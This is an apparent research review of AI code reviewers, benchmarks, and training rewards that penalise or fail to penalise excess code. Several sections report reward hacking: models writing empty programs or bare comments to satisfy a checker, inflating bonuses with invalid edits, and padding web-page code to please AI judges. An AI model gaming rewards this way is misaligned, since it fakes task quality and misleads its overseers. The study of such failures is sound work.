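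Yang and colleagues found that a default prompt can hold back valid findings when they replaced Copilot's prompt with one that asked for a more comprehensive review. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 findings per pull request to 4.4, and the share of known bugs among its first five findings rose from 70.0% to 75.5%. Needless code is usually less urgent than a bug, so a prompt that suppresses reports of some real bugs probably suppresses many comments about needless code too, though the study didn't count those comments.

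### Commands that look for needless code

Developers can run `/code-review` on their own computers before opening a pull request. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation described it as reporting both bugs and cleanups. By October, the documentation also stated that the cleanups depend on the model and the effort level. At low effort, the command reports only its highest-confidence findings, and higher levels cover more. With the `--fix` option, it also edits the code.

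The separate `/simplify` command finds and applies cleanups but doesn't search for bugs. A duplicate date parser therefore can't be left out of the results to make room for a security hole.

A cleanup need not make the program smaller. Replacing a duplicate date parser with a call to the original removes code, but making a slow function faster may add some. Anthropic's documentation explains what the commands look for but gives no figures for how much code they remove. To measure this, someone could run `/simplify` on a set of patches, count the statements before and after, and check that the tests still pass.

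A count of review comments would miss any code that these commands remove before the developer opens a pull request. If the developer runs `/simplify` first, GitHub receives the shorter patch but no comment proposing the removal.

### Human comments turned into tests

A benchmark for reviewers needs some way to decide which comments are right. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, took comments that people had made on real pull requests and turned them into tests. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, keeps 234 of the 1,313 comments they started with:

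| Step | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Collect human comments | 1,313 |
| Keep specific requests that a test could verify | 595 |
| Write a test that fails before the author's revision and passes after it | 481 |
| Confirm that a coding agent can pass the test by following the human comment | 234 |

To score a review tool, the researchers give its comments to the same coding agent, which revises the patch. The tool gets credit if the revised patch passes the test.

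This method can reward a tool for requesting a removal. If a human reviewer wrote "delete this helper", a test could read the source file and fail if the helper is still there. A tool that asks for the deletion would lead the agent to pass the test, while a tool that asks for better error handling in the helper would not. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the source text in this way, and the other 42 run the code.

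The selection may still exclude many comments that ask for code to be removed. The first filter drops requests for clarification, so it would probably drop questions such as "Why do we need this?" The last step drops comments that the coding agent could not carry out, and because coding agents often fail at large deletions, some requests for those may be missing too.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested four tools on the 184 pull requests that remained:

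| Tool | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect the source | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Despite the low scores, two annotators who read 92 of the comments judged 84% of them useful. The tools mostly raised different points from the human reviewers. They commented more often on testing and on robustness, which covers unusual inputs and other edge cases, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. Depending on the tool, they resolved only 7.9% to 27.0% of the maintainability concerns that people had raised.

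This is some of the best evidence that AI reviewers neglect the area where needless code belongs, but it is indirect. Maintainability in c-CRAB also covers readability, logging and consistency with the rest of the project, such as a human reviewer's request to check an environment variable the same way the existing code did. c-CRAB does not separate out requests to remove code. It also compares topics by their share of comments. Claude Code made 1,336 comments on these pull requests and humans made 234, so Claude Code could have raised more maintainability concerns in total even if they were a smaller share of its comments.

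### One comment under two measures

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around defects instead of human comments. They took bugs from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer reads that pull request and tries to find the bug. The researchers chose defects because defects cause verifiable faults. They consider style subjective and better left to linters (programs that check code against fixed rules) or human judgement.

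The benchmark has two measures. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known bug. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that either identify the bug or make another valid point. A language model judges each comment, and its instructions list maintainability as one kind of valid point.

Suppose a pull request contains the known bug and a helper function that nobody needs. If the judge accepts the comment "delete this helper" as valid, three possible reviews score as follows:

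| Comments in the review | Known bug detected | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Delete this helper | No | 1 of 1 |
| Fix the bug | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Fix the bug; delete this helper | Yes | 2 of 2 |

The request to delete the helper improves the detection rate only if the helper is itself the bug. It can raise the usefulness rate slightly, but it may also lower it. If 90% of a tool's comments are useful, an extra comment raises the expected rate only if it has more than a 90% chance of being judged useful. A tool tuned to this measure would therefore score better by not commenting on a helper that is probably, but not certainly, unnecessary.

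Usefulness ratings also depend on which model is the judge. For the same set of comments by GPT-5-mini, the usefulness rate was 95.5% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 36.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates for finding the known bug were much closer, at 25.9% and 23.0%. This supports basing the main measure on defects, even though that measure leaves out needless code.

The two measures can rank tools very differently. Gemini Code Assist, Google's review tool, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, while the best systems found about a third. Yet the judges considered 78.0% of Gemini's comments useful on average.

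Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench in a similar way, with 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and another 800 from a company's private code. Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before merging, and the rest use bugs found later. They filtered out comments about style, naming, tests and refactoring. A tool ranks its findings by severity and usually counts as successful if one of the first five matches the known bug. A request to delete a harmless helper gets no credit, and if it ranks among the first five, it can displace a finding that matches the bug.

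Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the open-source bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. AI reviewers are therefore improving quickly at finding bugs, but these scores don't show whether they are also getting better at noticing needless code.

In CRBugBench, people were better than AI reviewers at catching bugs that affect maintainability (an odds ratio of 2.7), while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs. Yang and colleagues think that models neglect less critical problems because their training and instructions emphasise high-impact ones. This is only limited evidence about how AI reviewers treat bloated code, because the benchmark excludes ordinary refactoring and counts only maintainability problems that qualify as bugs.

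### From a reported bug to extra code

Instructing AI reviewers to look for defects could make code longer. The instructions lead a reviewer to look for unhandled cases, which are often fixed by adding a new check, and the author then adds it. A benchmark that rewards a reviewer only for finding unhandled cases does not discourage this growth.

Pereira and colleagues' prompts for their own reviewers illustrate the first two steps. In one, they tell the model to look for unhandled missing values, empty arrays and boundary conditions, and give a sample comment that reports a missing check and proposes a new `if` statement. In the second, used after the first review, they tell the model that it has probably missed bugs and should search again, including for missing validation. Neither prompt mentions unnecessary code in the patch.

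A case from c-CRAB fits the same pattern. A function in python-telegram-bot, a library for building chat bots, read the contents of the first row of a keyboard layout before checking that the row was a list. Both Codex and a human reviewer pointed out that an input such as `[1]` would crash it. Adding a check fixes this and improves the program.

The second step often fails because many defects can be fixed without adding code. CR-Bench-v2's bug types include unreachable code and unwanted features, which a developer can fix by deleting code. A bug-focused reviewer could therefore propose many deletions, but only where the needless code is also faulty.

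A fix can add lines without making the program more complicated. One Django bug in CR-Bench-v2 came from a search that returned two kinds of database index instead of one. The developer fixed it by adding `'unique': False` to the search conditions, then spread the call over six lines because it no longer fitted neatly on one. The patch added five lines but no statements or branches.

The same problem can also have a longer and a shorter fix. In PostHog, a tool for analysing how people use software, a developer limited each entry in a list of column names to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a field type without that limit, which removes the setting. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested either matching it to a 400-character limit elsewhere or documenting it, neither of which makes the code simpler. This single example can't show how often AI reviewers find the right problem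 but propose the less simple fix.

Code authors can also stop the process at the third step by rejecting the suggestion. They rejected most of the AI suggestions that Zhong and colleagues studied, and the ones they adopted added little code on average.

### Why designers focus on defects

The main argument for a narrow scope is that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that OpenAI accepted a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to be worth the time it takes to read, and they express this as a formula:

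```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Here are two comments with invented figures, in minutes of developers' time:

```
missing check:     0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +41
needless helper:   0.6 × 10 − 8 − 0.4 × 10 =  −6
```

The second comment takes longer to check because the author has to search the project for anything that needs the helper. Under these assumptions, the tool should report the missing check and ignore the helper. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that a correct comment on style can have negative value if it is about something trivial, such as a typo in a researcher's private notebook.

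The answer depends heavily on how much time is saved. If removing the helper saves 30 minutes over the life of the project instead of 10, its value rises to +6. That saving is hard to estimate because it is spread over everyone who later reads or changes the code. The pull request's author must do the checking now and may never see the benefit. A missed bug, by contrast, can cause a failure that someone traces back to a particular change.

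Another argument is that people can verify defects more easily than they can agree on simplicity. A developer can check a reported bug by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. Whether to merge two similar functions depends on how the project is likely to change, and experienced developers may disagree about that. Experts disagree even on simpler questions. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, three experts sorted 60 AI comments into bug reports, other valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of experts agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments.

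These are good reasons to keep doubtful style comments out of an automatic review, but weaker reasons to ignore all needless code, because some of it is as easy to verify as a bug. A tool can check whether a function is unused by searching for its callers, or run the tests after replacing a duplicate. The tests in c-CRAB also show that a benchmark can check for a specific removal once a reviewer and an author have agreed on it.

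Leaving simplicity to linters and people also assumes that one of them will deal with it. A linter can flag an unused import but will often miss two date parsers that do the same job in different ways. People can spot those if they look, but *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found no human activity after the AI review in more than half of 518,000 merged pull requests. Some people may have read the code without leaving a trace, but the AI reviewer was probably the last to look at it in many of these cases.

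### Tuning on what developers accept

Companies also adjust their reviewers according to how developers respond. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment, collects the reactions after the pull request merges, and uses them to tune the reviewer. But *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 10% of comments from an automated reviewer Google deployed to check coding practices received explicit feedback. It estimates from later code changes that developers resolved about 40% of the comments.

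Code changes therefore provide much more data than buttons do. At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which Trębacz and colleagues present as evidence that the comments are worth acting on.

Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, has used this signal to train part of its reviewer. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe a system with three stages:

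1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments on a pull request.
2. A second language model discards those that do not match the code.
3. A smaller model predicts whether each remaining comment will lead to a change, and the system posts only those that score high enough.

The researchers trained the smaller model on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether it led to a change. Atlassian says a comment counts as a success if the author later changed the line it was attached to. A comment saying "delete this helper" therefore succeeds if the author deletes the line, but also if they rename the helper or make it longer. The labels reward comments that lead to edits, whether those add or remove code.

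A filter like this can still block all comments of one type even if authors accept them only modestly less often than others. Suppose authors act on 50% of comments about missing checks and 25% of comments about needless code, and the system posts only comments with a predicted chance of at least 40%. If the filter can identify a comment's topic but not whether a suggested removal is justified, it posts all the comments about checks and none about needless code, including the quarter that authors would have acted on. Atlassian's filter had little information for judging whether a removal was justified, because it read only the comment's text and not the code.

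The published results give no sign that this happened. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that developers most often resolved comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. Users also praised the tool for spotting redundancies, such as a duplicate method name. A filter trained on these responses might well favour cleanup, but we can't be sure, because readability comments can be about adding an explanation or choosing a clearer name as well as shortening code.

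Overall, developers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.5% of human reviewers' comments in the same week of July 2025. When Atlassian extended the tool from a few internal projects to all of them, RovoDev's rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the comment filter on data from the wider group. The original filter was based on which comments the first group of developers tended to act on, so training it on a team that rarely acts on requests to simplify code could lead the tool to make few such requests.

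CodeReviewBench uses the same kind of signal to rank tools. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues analysed about 500,000 pull requests and had a language model match each AI suggestion to what the author did next. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that authors acted on. Recall is the share of the issues authors fixed that the tool had raised. The published scores for the spring of 2026 imply these figures for two popular tools:

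| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 55% | 50% |
| Cursor | 69% | 35% |

CodeRabbit catches more of the problems that pull request authors later fix, but a larger share of its suggestions lead to no fix. These rates are far above the 16.6% adoption that Zhong and colleagues found, partly because CodeReviewBench leaves out pull requests with no human response and accepts a partial match between the suggestion and the fix.

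This benchmark gives the comment "delete this helper" full credit if the author deletes the helper. But it covers only merged pull requests, so a tool gets no credit for the larger reduction when its comment convinces an author that a patch is unnecessary and the author closes it. The tool also gets no credit if the author merges the patch and removes the duplicate code in a later one. Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks.

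Acceptance rates also don't show what happens to human review. At Atlassian, pull requests with RovoDev comments received an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45 for those without. Atlassian counts this as saved reviewer time, which it may be. But in a separate test on 1,468 older pull requests, RovoDev made the same point as a human reviewer in only 7% of them. If the tool discourages people from commenting, it may not replace what they would have written, including requests to remove code. The two groups of pull requests may also have differed in other ways, although human comments fell across the company after Atlassian enabled the tool widely.

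## Training rewards that count more than passing tests

If a test-only reward doesn't penalise excess code, the obvious remedy is to add size or quality to the reward. Researchers have tried this in several ways, mostly with small models and short programs. In the clearest success, penalising the size of correct repairs made edits much smaller with little or no loss of correctness. Rewards for broader quality have mainly improved scores on the same measure used as the reward.

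### A fixed price per line

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount for every line a patch adds:

```
reward = (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × lines added
```

With a penalty of 0.005 per line, the two-line Django fix gets a reward of 0.99 and the eight-line version gets 0.96. The penalty also removes the incentive to add guards just in case. A ten-line guard that raises the chance of passing from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 0.05 to the expected reward, but the penalty subtracts 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, so there is no net gain.

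The per-line penalty can discourage the model from attempting larger tasks. At 0.005 per line, a correct 200-line feature earns 1 − 200 × 0.005 = 0, the same as an empty patch. If a 200-line attempt has a 60% chance of passing, its expected reward is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the model does better by submitting nothing. Cutting the penalty to 0.001 per line would raise the correct feature's reward to 0.80, but the penalty for the guard would fall to only 0.01, and adding it would again increase the expected reward.

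A cap on the penalty limits how much reward a large feature loses. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair programs, scores example patches partly with a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a fixed maximum. If the penalty is 0.005 per line and the maximum is 0.2, the 200-line feature receives 0.80. But the penalty stops growing at 40 lines, so passing patches of 60 and 600 lines receive the same reward.

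A model could also lower its line count without simplifying the code, for example by nesting conditional expressions on one line. A version that rewards deletions is even riskier. At 0.005 a line, deleting 200 lines that no test covers would earn as much as passing the tests, even if those lines were safeguards. These problems are inferred from the formula, as no experiment described here used exactly this reward.

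*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a training bonus for responses that contain several separate edits. The team compared nine candidate models trained with the bonus and nine trained without it. The median number of edits was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without, but the edits made with the bonus were less often valid and did worse on measures of user acceptance. The team attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. Because of these results, the team favoured removing such bonuses.

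### Comparing correct repairs with one another

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, avoid a fixed price by comparing each correct repair with the other correct repairs of the same bug. An incorrect repair earns 0. A correct one earns:

```
z      = (edit size − average edit size of correct attempts) / standard deviation
reward = 1 − β × sigmoid(z)
```

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when enough attempts at a task are correct, so it does not discourage large changes while the model still solves the task too rarely.

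Suppose that six of eight attempts pass, three with 12-line edits and three with 60-line edits. With β set to 0.5 for illustration, GRPO gives these results:

| Attempt | Reward, tests only | Advantage, tests only | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, 12 lines | 1 | +0.58 | 0.87 | +0.89 |
| Passes, 60 lines | 1 | +0.58 | 0.63 | +0.21 |
| Fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.66 |

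Training still reinforces both passing patches, but it reinforces the short one about four times as strongly. A correct 200-line feature also always earns more than a failure, because its reward cannot fall below 0.5 and a failure earns 0.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a weakness of the formula, because passing patches of 12 and 13 lines would get exactly the same rewards as the patches of 12 and 60 lines in the table. One useful extra line would then reduce the reward as much as 48 useless ones. Even if that line raised the chance of passing from 0.80 to 0.85, adding it would lower the expected reward from about 0.69 to 0.54.

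Ke and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models repaired short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For each model and language, the team trained one version on correctness alone and another with the edit penalty, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. In the results below, an edit counts as small if it is no larger than the reference fix.

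| Model and language | Measure | Before training | Tests only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | Correct | 53.8% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| | Correct with a small edit | 33.7% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | Correct | 86.3% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| | Correct with a small edit | 60.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | Correct | 45.9% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| | Correct with a small edit | 34.1% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
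| 7B, Verilog | Correct | 57.4% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| | Correct with a small edit | 36.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a test-only reward can change how a model edits code. In three of the four cases, training with this reward made small correct repairs less common, even as the model solved more tasks. Edits grew during this training until the models changed more than 0.6 lines for every line of the faulty program. Ke and colleagues think the models were rewriting large sections until something worked instead of finding the bug.

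The experiment shows that test-only training can produce bigger rewrites, but not that it produces longer programs. A model can rewrite every line and leave the program the same length.

The penalty may also have narrowed the range of solutions the smaller model tried. Given ten attempts at each Python task, the 3B model solved 86.5% before training and 81.1% after training with the penalty. The 7B model's rate fell by less than a percentage point.

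Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to make smaller repairs, using the short functions they had inserted bugs into. When they trained it to imitate minimal repairs, it learned to fix the kinds of bug in the examples but did not generalise well to others. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both passing tests and staying close to the original code worked better. The model trained this way passed the tests in 78.2% of cases on new kinds of bug, did little unnecessary editing, and lost no general coding ability.

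Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written each one. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear preference, most of them found the repair with less unnecessary editing easier to review. This supports rewarding small edits for bug fixes, but we can't infer from it how large a new feature should be.

### Comparing with a developer's patch

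A developer patch gives a rough idea of how much change a task needs. *CROCODIL* (2026) uses one in part of its reward:

```
size   = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)
reward = 1 / (1 + α × model's size / developer's size)
```

The setting α controls how steeply the reward falls as the edit grows. With α set to 1, an edit as large as the developer's earns 0.50, whether that is two lines or 200. For the Django fix, leaving out indentation, the sizes are:

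```
developer's version:  (46 + 1) × (2 + 1)  =   141
longer version:       (185 + 1) × (8 + 1) = 1,674
```

The longer version gets a reward of 0.08. Putting the developer's whole fix on one line would raise its reward from 0.50 to 0.59, so this formula also gives dense code a slight advantage. An empty patch would get 0.99, so a size reward needs to be combined with one for correctness.

The developer's patch may be longer than necessary, but the model doesn't have to copy it, because a shorter solution earns more than 0.50. A correct patch that takes a different, longer approach loses reward, even if the extra code is worth having.

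### Testing what can be removed

A removal test would delete each part of a patch in turn, rerun the tests, and penalise any part whose absence didn't change the results, so it wouldn't need to compare sizes.

In the Django example, the removal test would find no excess code if the tests tried both a missing username and a missing password. Deleting any single line or `if` block of the eight-line version would make a test fail, although rewriting the patch would eliminate six lines. The removal test would also miss a duplicate date parser, because deleting the parser breaks the code that calls it. If the tests tried only a missing username, the removal test would penalise the password check, which is needed.

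*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measures patches in a related way, assessing each part of an agent's edit separately so that a valid alternative to the developer's solution does not count as excess. It mentions training models to write smaller patches only as a possibility. Using a removal test as a training reward is therefore still a proposal, and it would require many extra test runs for every attempt.

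### Rewards based on linters

Linters take little compute to run and need no reference patch. Some of their warnings, such as those for unused imports and unreachable code, directly identify excess code, but most of their checks have little to do with length.

In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward that combined unit tests, a syntax check, the Ruff linter, and a comparison of the code's data flow with that of a reference solution. The share of short Python problems the model solved on one attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The combined reward improved correctness, but the linter's contribution is unknown because they published no measure of code quality and did not train a version without the linter. They left length bias in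 the reward to future work.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- whether they could extract code from the response
- whether the code was valid Python
- its score from the linter Pylint
- its similarity to a reference solution
- the share of tests it passed

Qwen2.5-Coder's score on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 88.4% to 91.5% with the test reward but fell to 85.4% with the Pylint reward. For each of the other three models, the Pylint reward beat the test reward on at least three of five benchmarks. When Ouyang and colleagues added the first and last rewards together, one model's HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 47.6%. Introducing four of the rewards in stages brought it back to 64.6%.

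All of these benchmarks measure correctness, and Ouyang and colleagues note that their results don't cover readability or maintainability. A Pylint reward could even encourage padding, because Pylint's default formula divides a weighted count of problems by the number of statements. Two ordinary warnings in ten statements give a score of 8 out of 10, and adding ten statements that trigger no warnings raises the score to 9.

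In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured code quality as well as test results. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models using unit tests and MyPy, which checks Python code for problems with data types. The table shows the share of programming tasks for which the model's code passed all the tests, had no problems found by MyPy, or met both conditions.

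| Model | Reward | Passed tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (untrained) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | None (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

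Adding MyPy to the reward produced much cleaner code by MyPy's standards without reducing correctness. But the researchers measured quality with the same tool they had used in the reward. MyPy flags missing type annotations but not duplicate functions, so this result is not evidence that the programs became simpler.

The smallest model's collapse under the MyPy-only reward shows how easily a model can satisfy a checker without doing the task. In an earlier experiment on security problems, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained with a quality-only reward learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Averaging the two rewards doesn't fully remove this incentive. With equal weights, an empty program with no violations would earn 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but lacks a single type annotation.

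Kadam tested whether gains from a linter reward carry over to other measures. He trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing the tests without linter warnings, then compared them with the original models. He gave each model the same number of attempts and chose the best attempt in the same way.

| Model | Version | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | AI judge's score (1 to 5) |
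|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Original | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| | Trained | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Original | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| | Trained | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Warnings fell by about a third, while complexity and the judge's scores barely changed. The effect on correctness was inconsistent. On an extended version of HumanEval, the 31B model's score fell from 94.0% to 88.3% and the 26B model's rose from 86.4% to 92.9%. On newer contest problems, both models' scores fell by a little over a point, which was within the margin of error.

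Kadam cites a study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied an automated code checker. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had an agent modify code that either a person or an agent had written for an earlier change. In some cases, both starting versions passed their tests, but the agent's new change worked only on the human-written one. Standard maintainability measures generally did not explain the differences, which raises a more basic doubt about automated checks.

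### AI judges and longer code

A language model can grade qualities that linters miss, such as whether a function duplicates one elsewhere in the project. It may score the code on each criterion in a list, called a rubric, or predict which of two answers people would prefer.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends reserving preference rewards for secondary goals and, where possible, applying them only once the code runs correctly. It describes one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the final program works. This advice comes from synthesizing earlier work, not from a controlled comparison, but the experiments by Yao and colleagues support its reasoning. An empty program would receive no reward under such a rule, though a working program could still receive a higher one because of the judge's biases, including any preference for longer code.

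The clearest sign of such a preference comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to build web pages, using AI judges that scored screenshots and source code. The models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly verbose styling and JavaScript code. The team then tried a judge that first had a program operate each page in a browser by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. With this judge, output length stayed stable, and scores on test tasks were higher than with the other judges. The change removed an incentive to write more code but did not reward writing less.

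A judge can look reliable and still be a poor reward. In the same work, the rubric judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two answers. Reinforcement learning scores individual answers, so agreement on individual comparisons is probably more relevant.

Superficial details can also sway AI judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that the longer a program's variable names were, the more likely AI judges were to call it correct, whether or not it was. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The judges were assessing correctness, and longer names do not necessarily add lines, so this is only indirect evidence that judges reward excess code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that studies of bias in code judges often cover only one bias or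 one task.

Training can magnify a small bias in the judge that scores a model's work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with judges that favoured certain wording or self-praise. Eventually, the model's reward kept climbing while its score with the bias removed stalled or fell. The tasks weren't about code, but a judge that favoured long programs could cause the same problem.

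AI judges can be useful if researchers control for length. Kadam used a length-controlled judge, and its scores agreed fairly well with his own ratings of 440 pieces of code (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Results vary widely across studies, and he cites one in which an AI judge's readability scores had almost no correlation with people's. A judge that agrees with people before training may also become less accurate once a model trains against it. Kadam found no study that used a length-controlled judge as a reward for code.

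### What laboratories disclose about grading quality

For web pages, the Qwen team used a checklist averaging 25.9 items per task, of which 38% concerned whether the page worked and 7% were technical. The team added the browser-based judge to the full training of its Qwen-Max models. For repairs to existing projects, the reward still came from tests, with a penalty for suspicious shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. A separate "quality judge" checked whether the tasks and tests were sound, but did not grade the model's code.

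The team also trained models on feedback from the company's own engineers, who could complain about needless code. Of the negative responses, 56.6% were about faulty execution and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. The main categories don't show how many of the remaining complaints, if any, were about excess code.

GitHub discloses less about its inline editing model. Its grader penalises invalid edits during reinforcement learning, and the team also tested whether to penalise valid but suboptimal ones. OpenAI's brief statement about style in codex-1's training and Anthropic's published FrontierCode results do not show how either company rewards quality.
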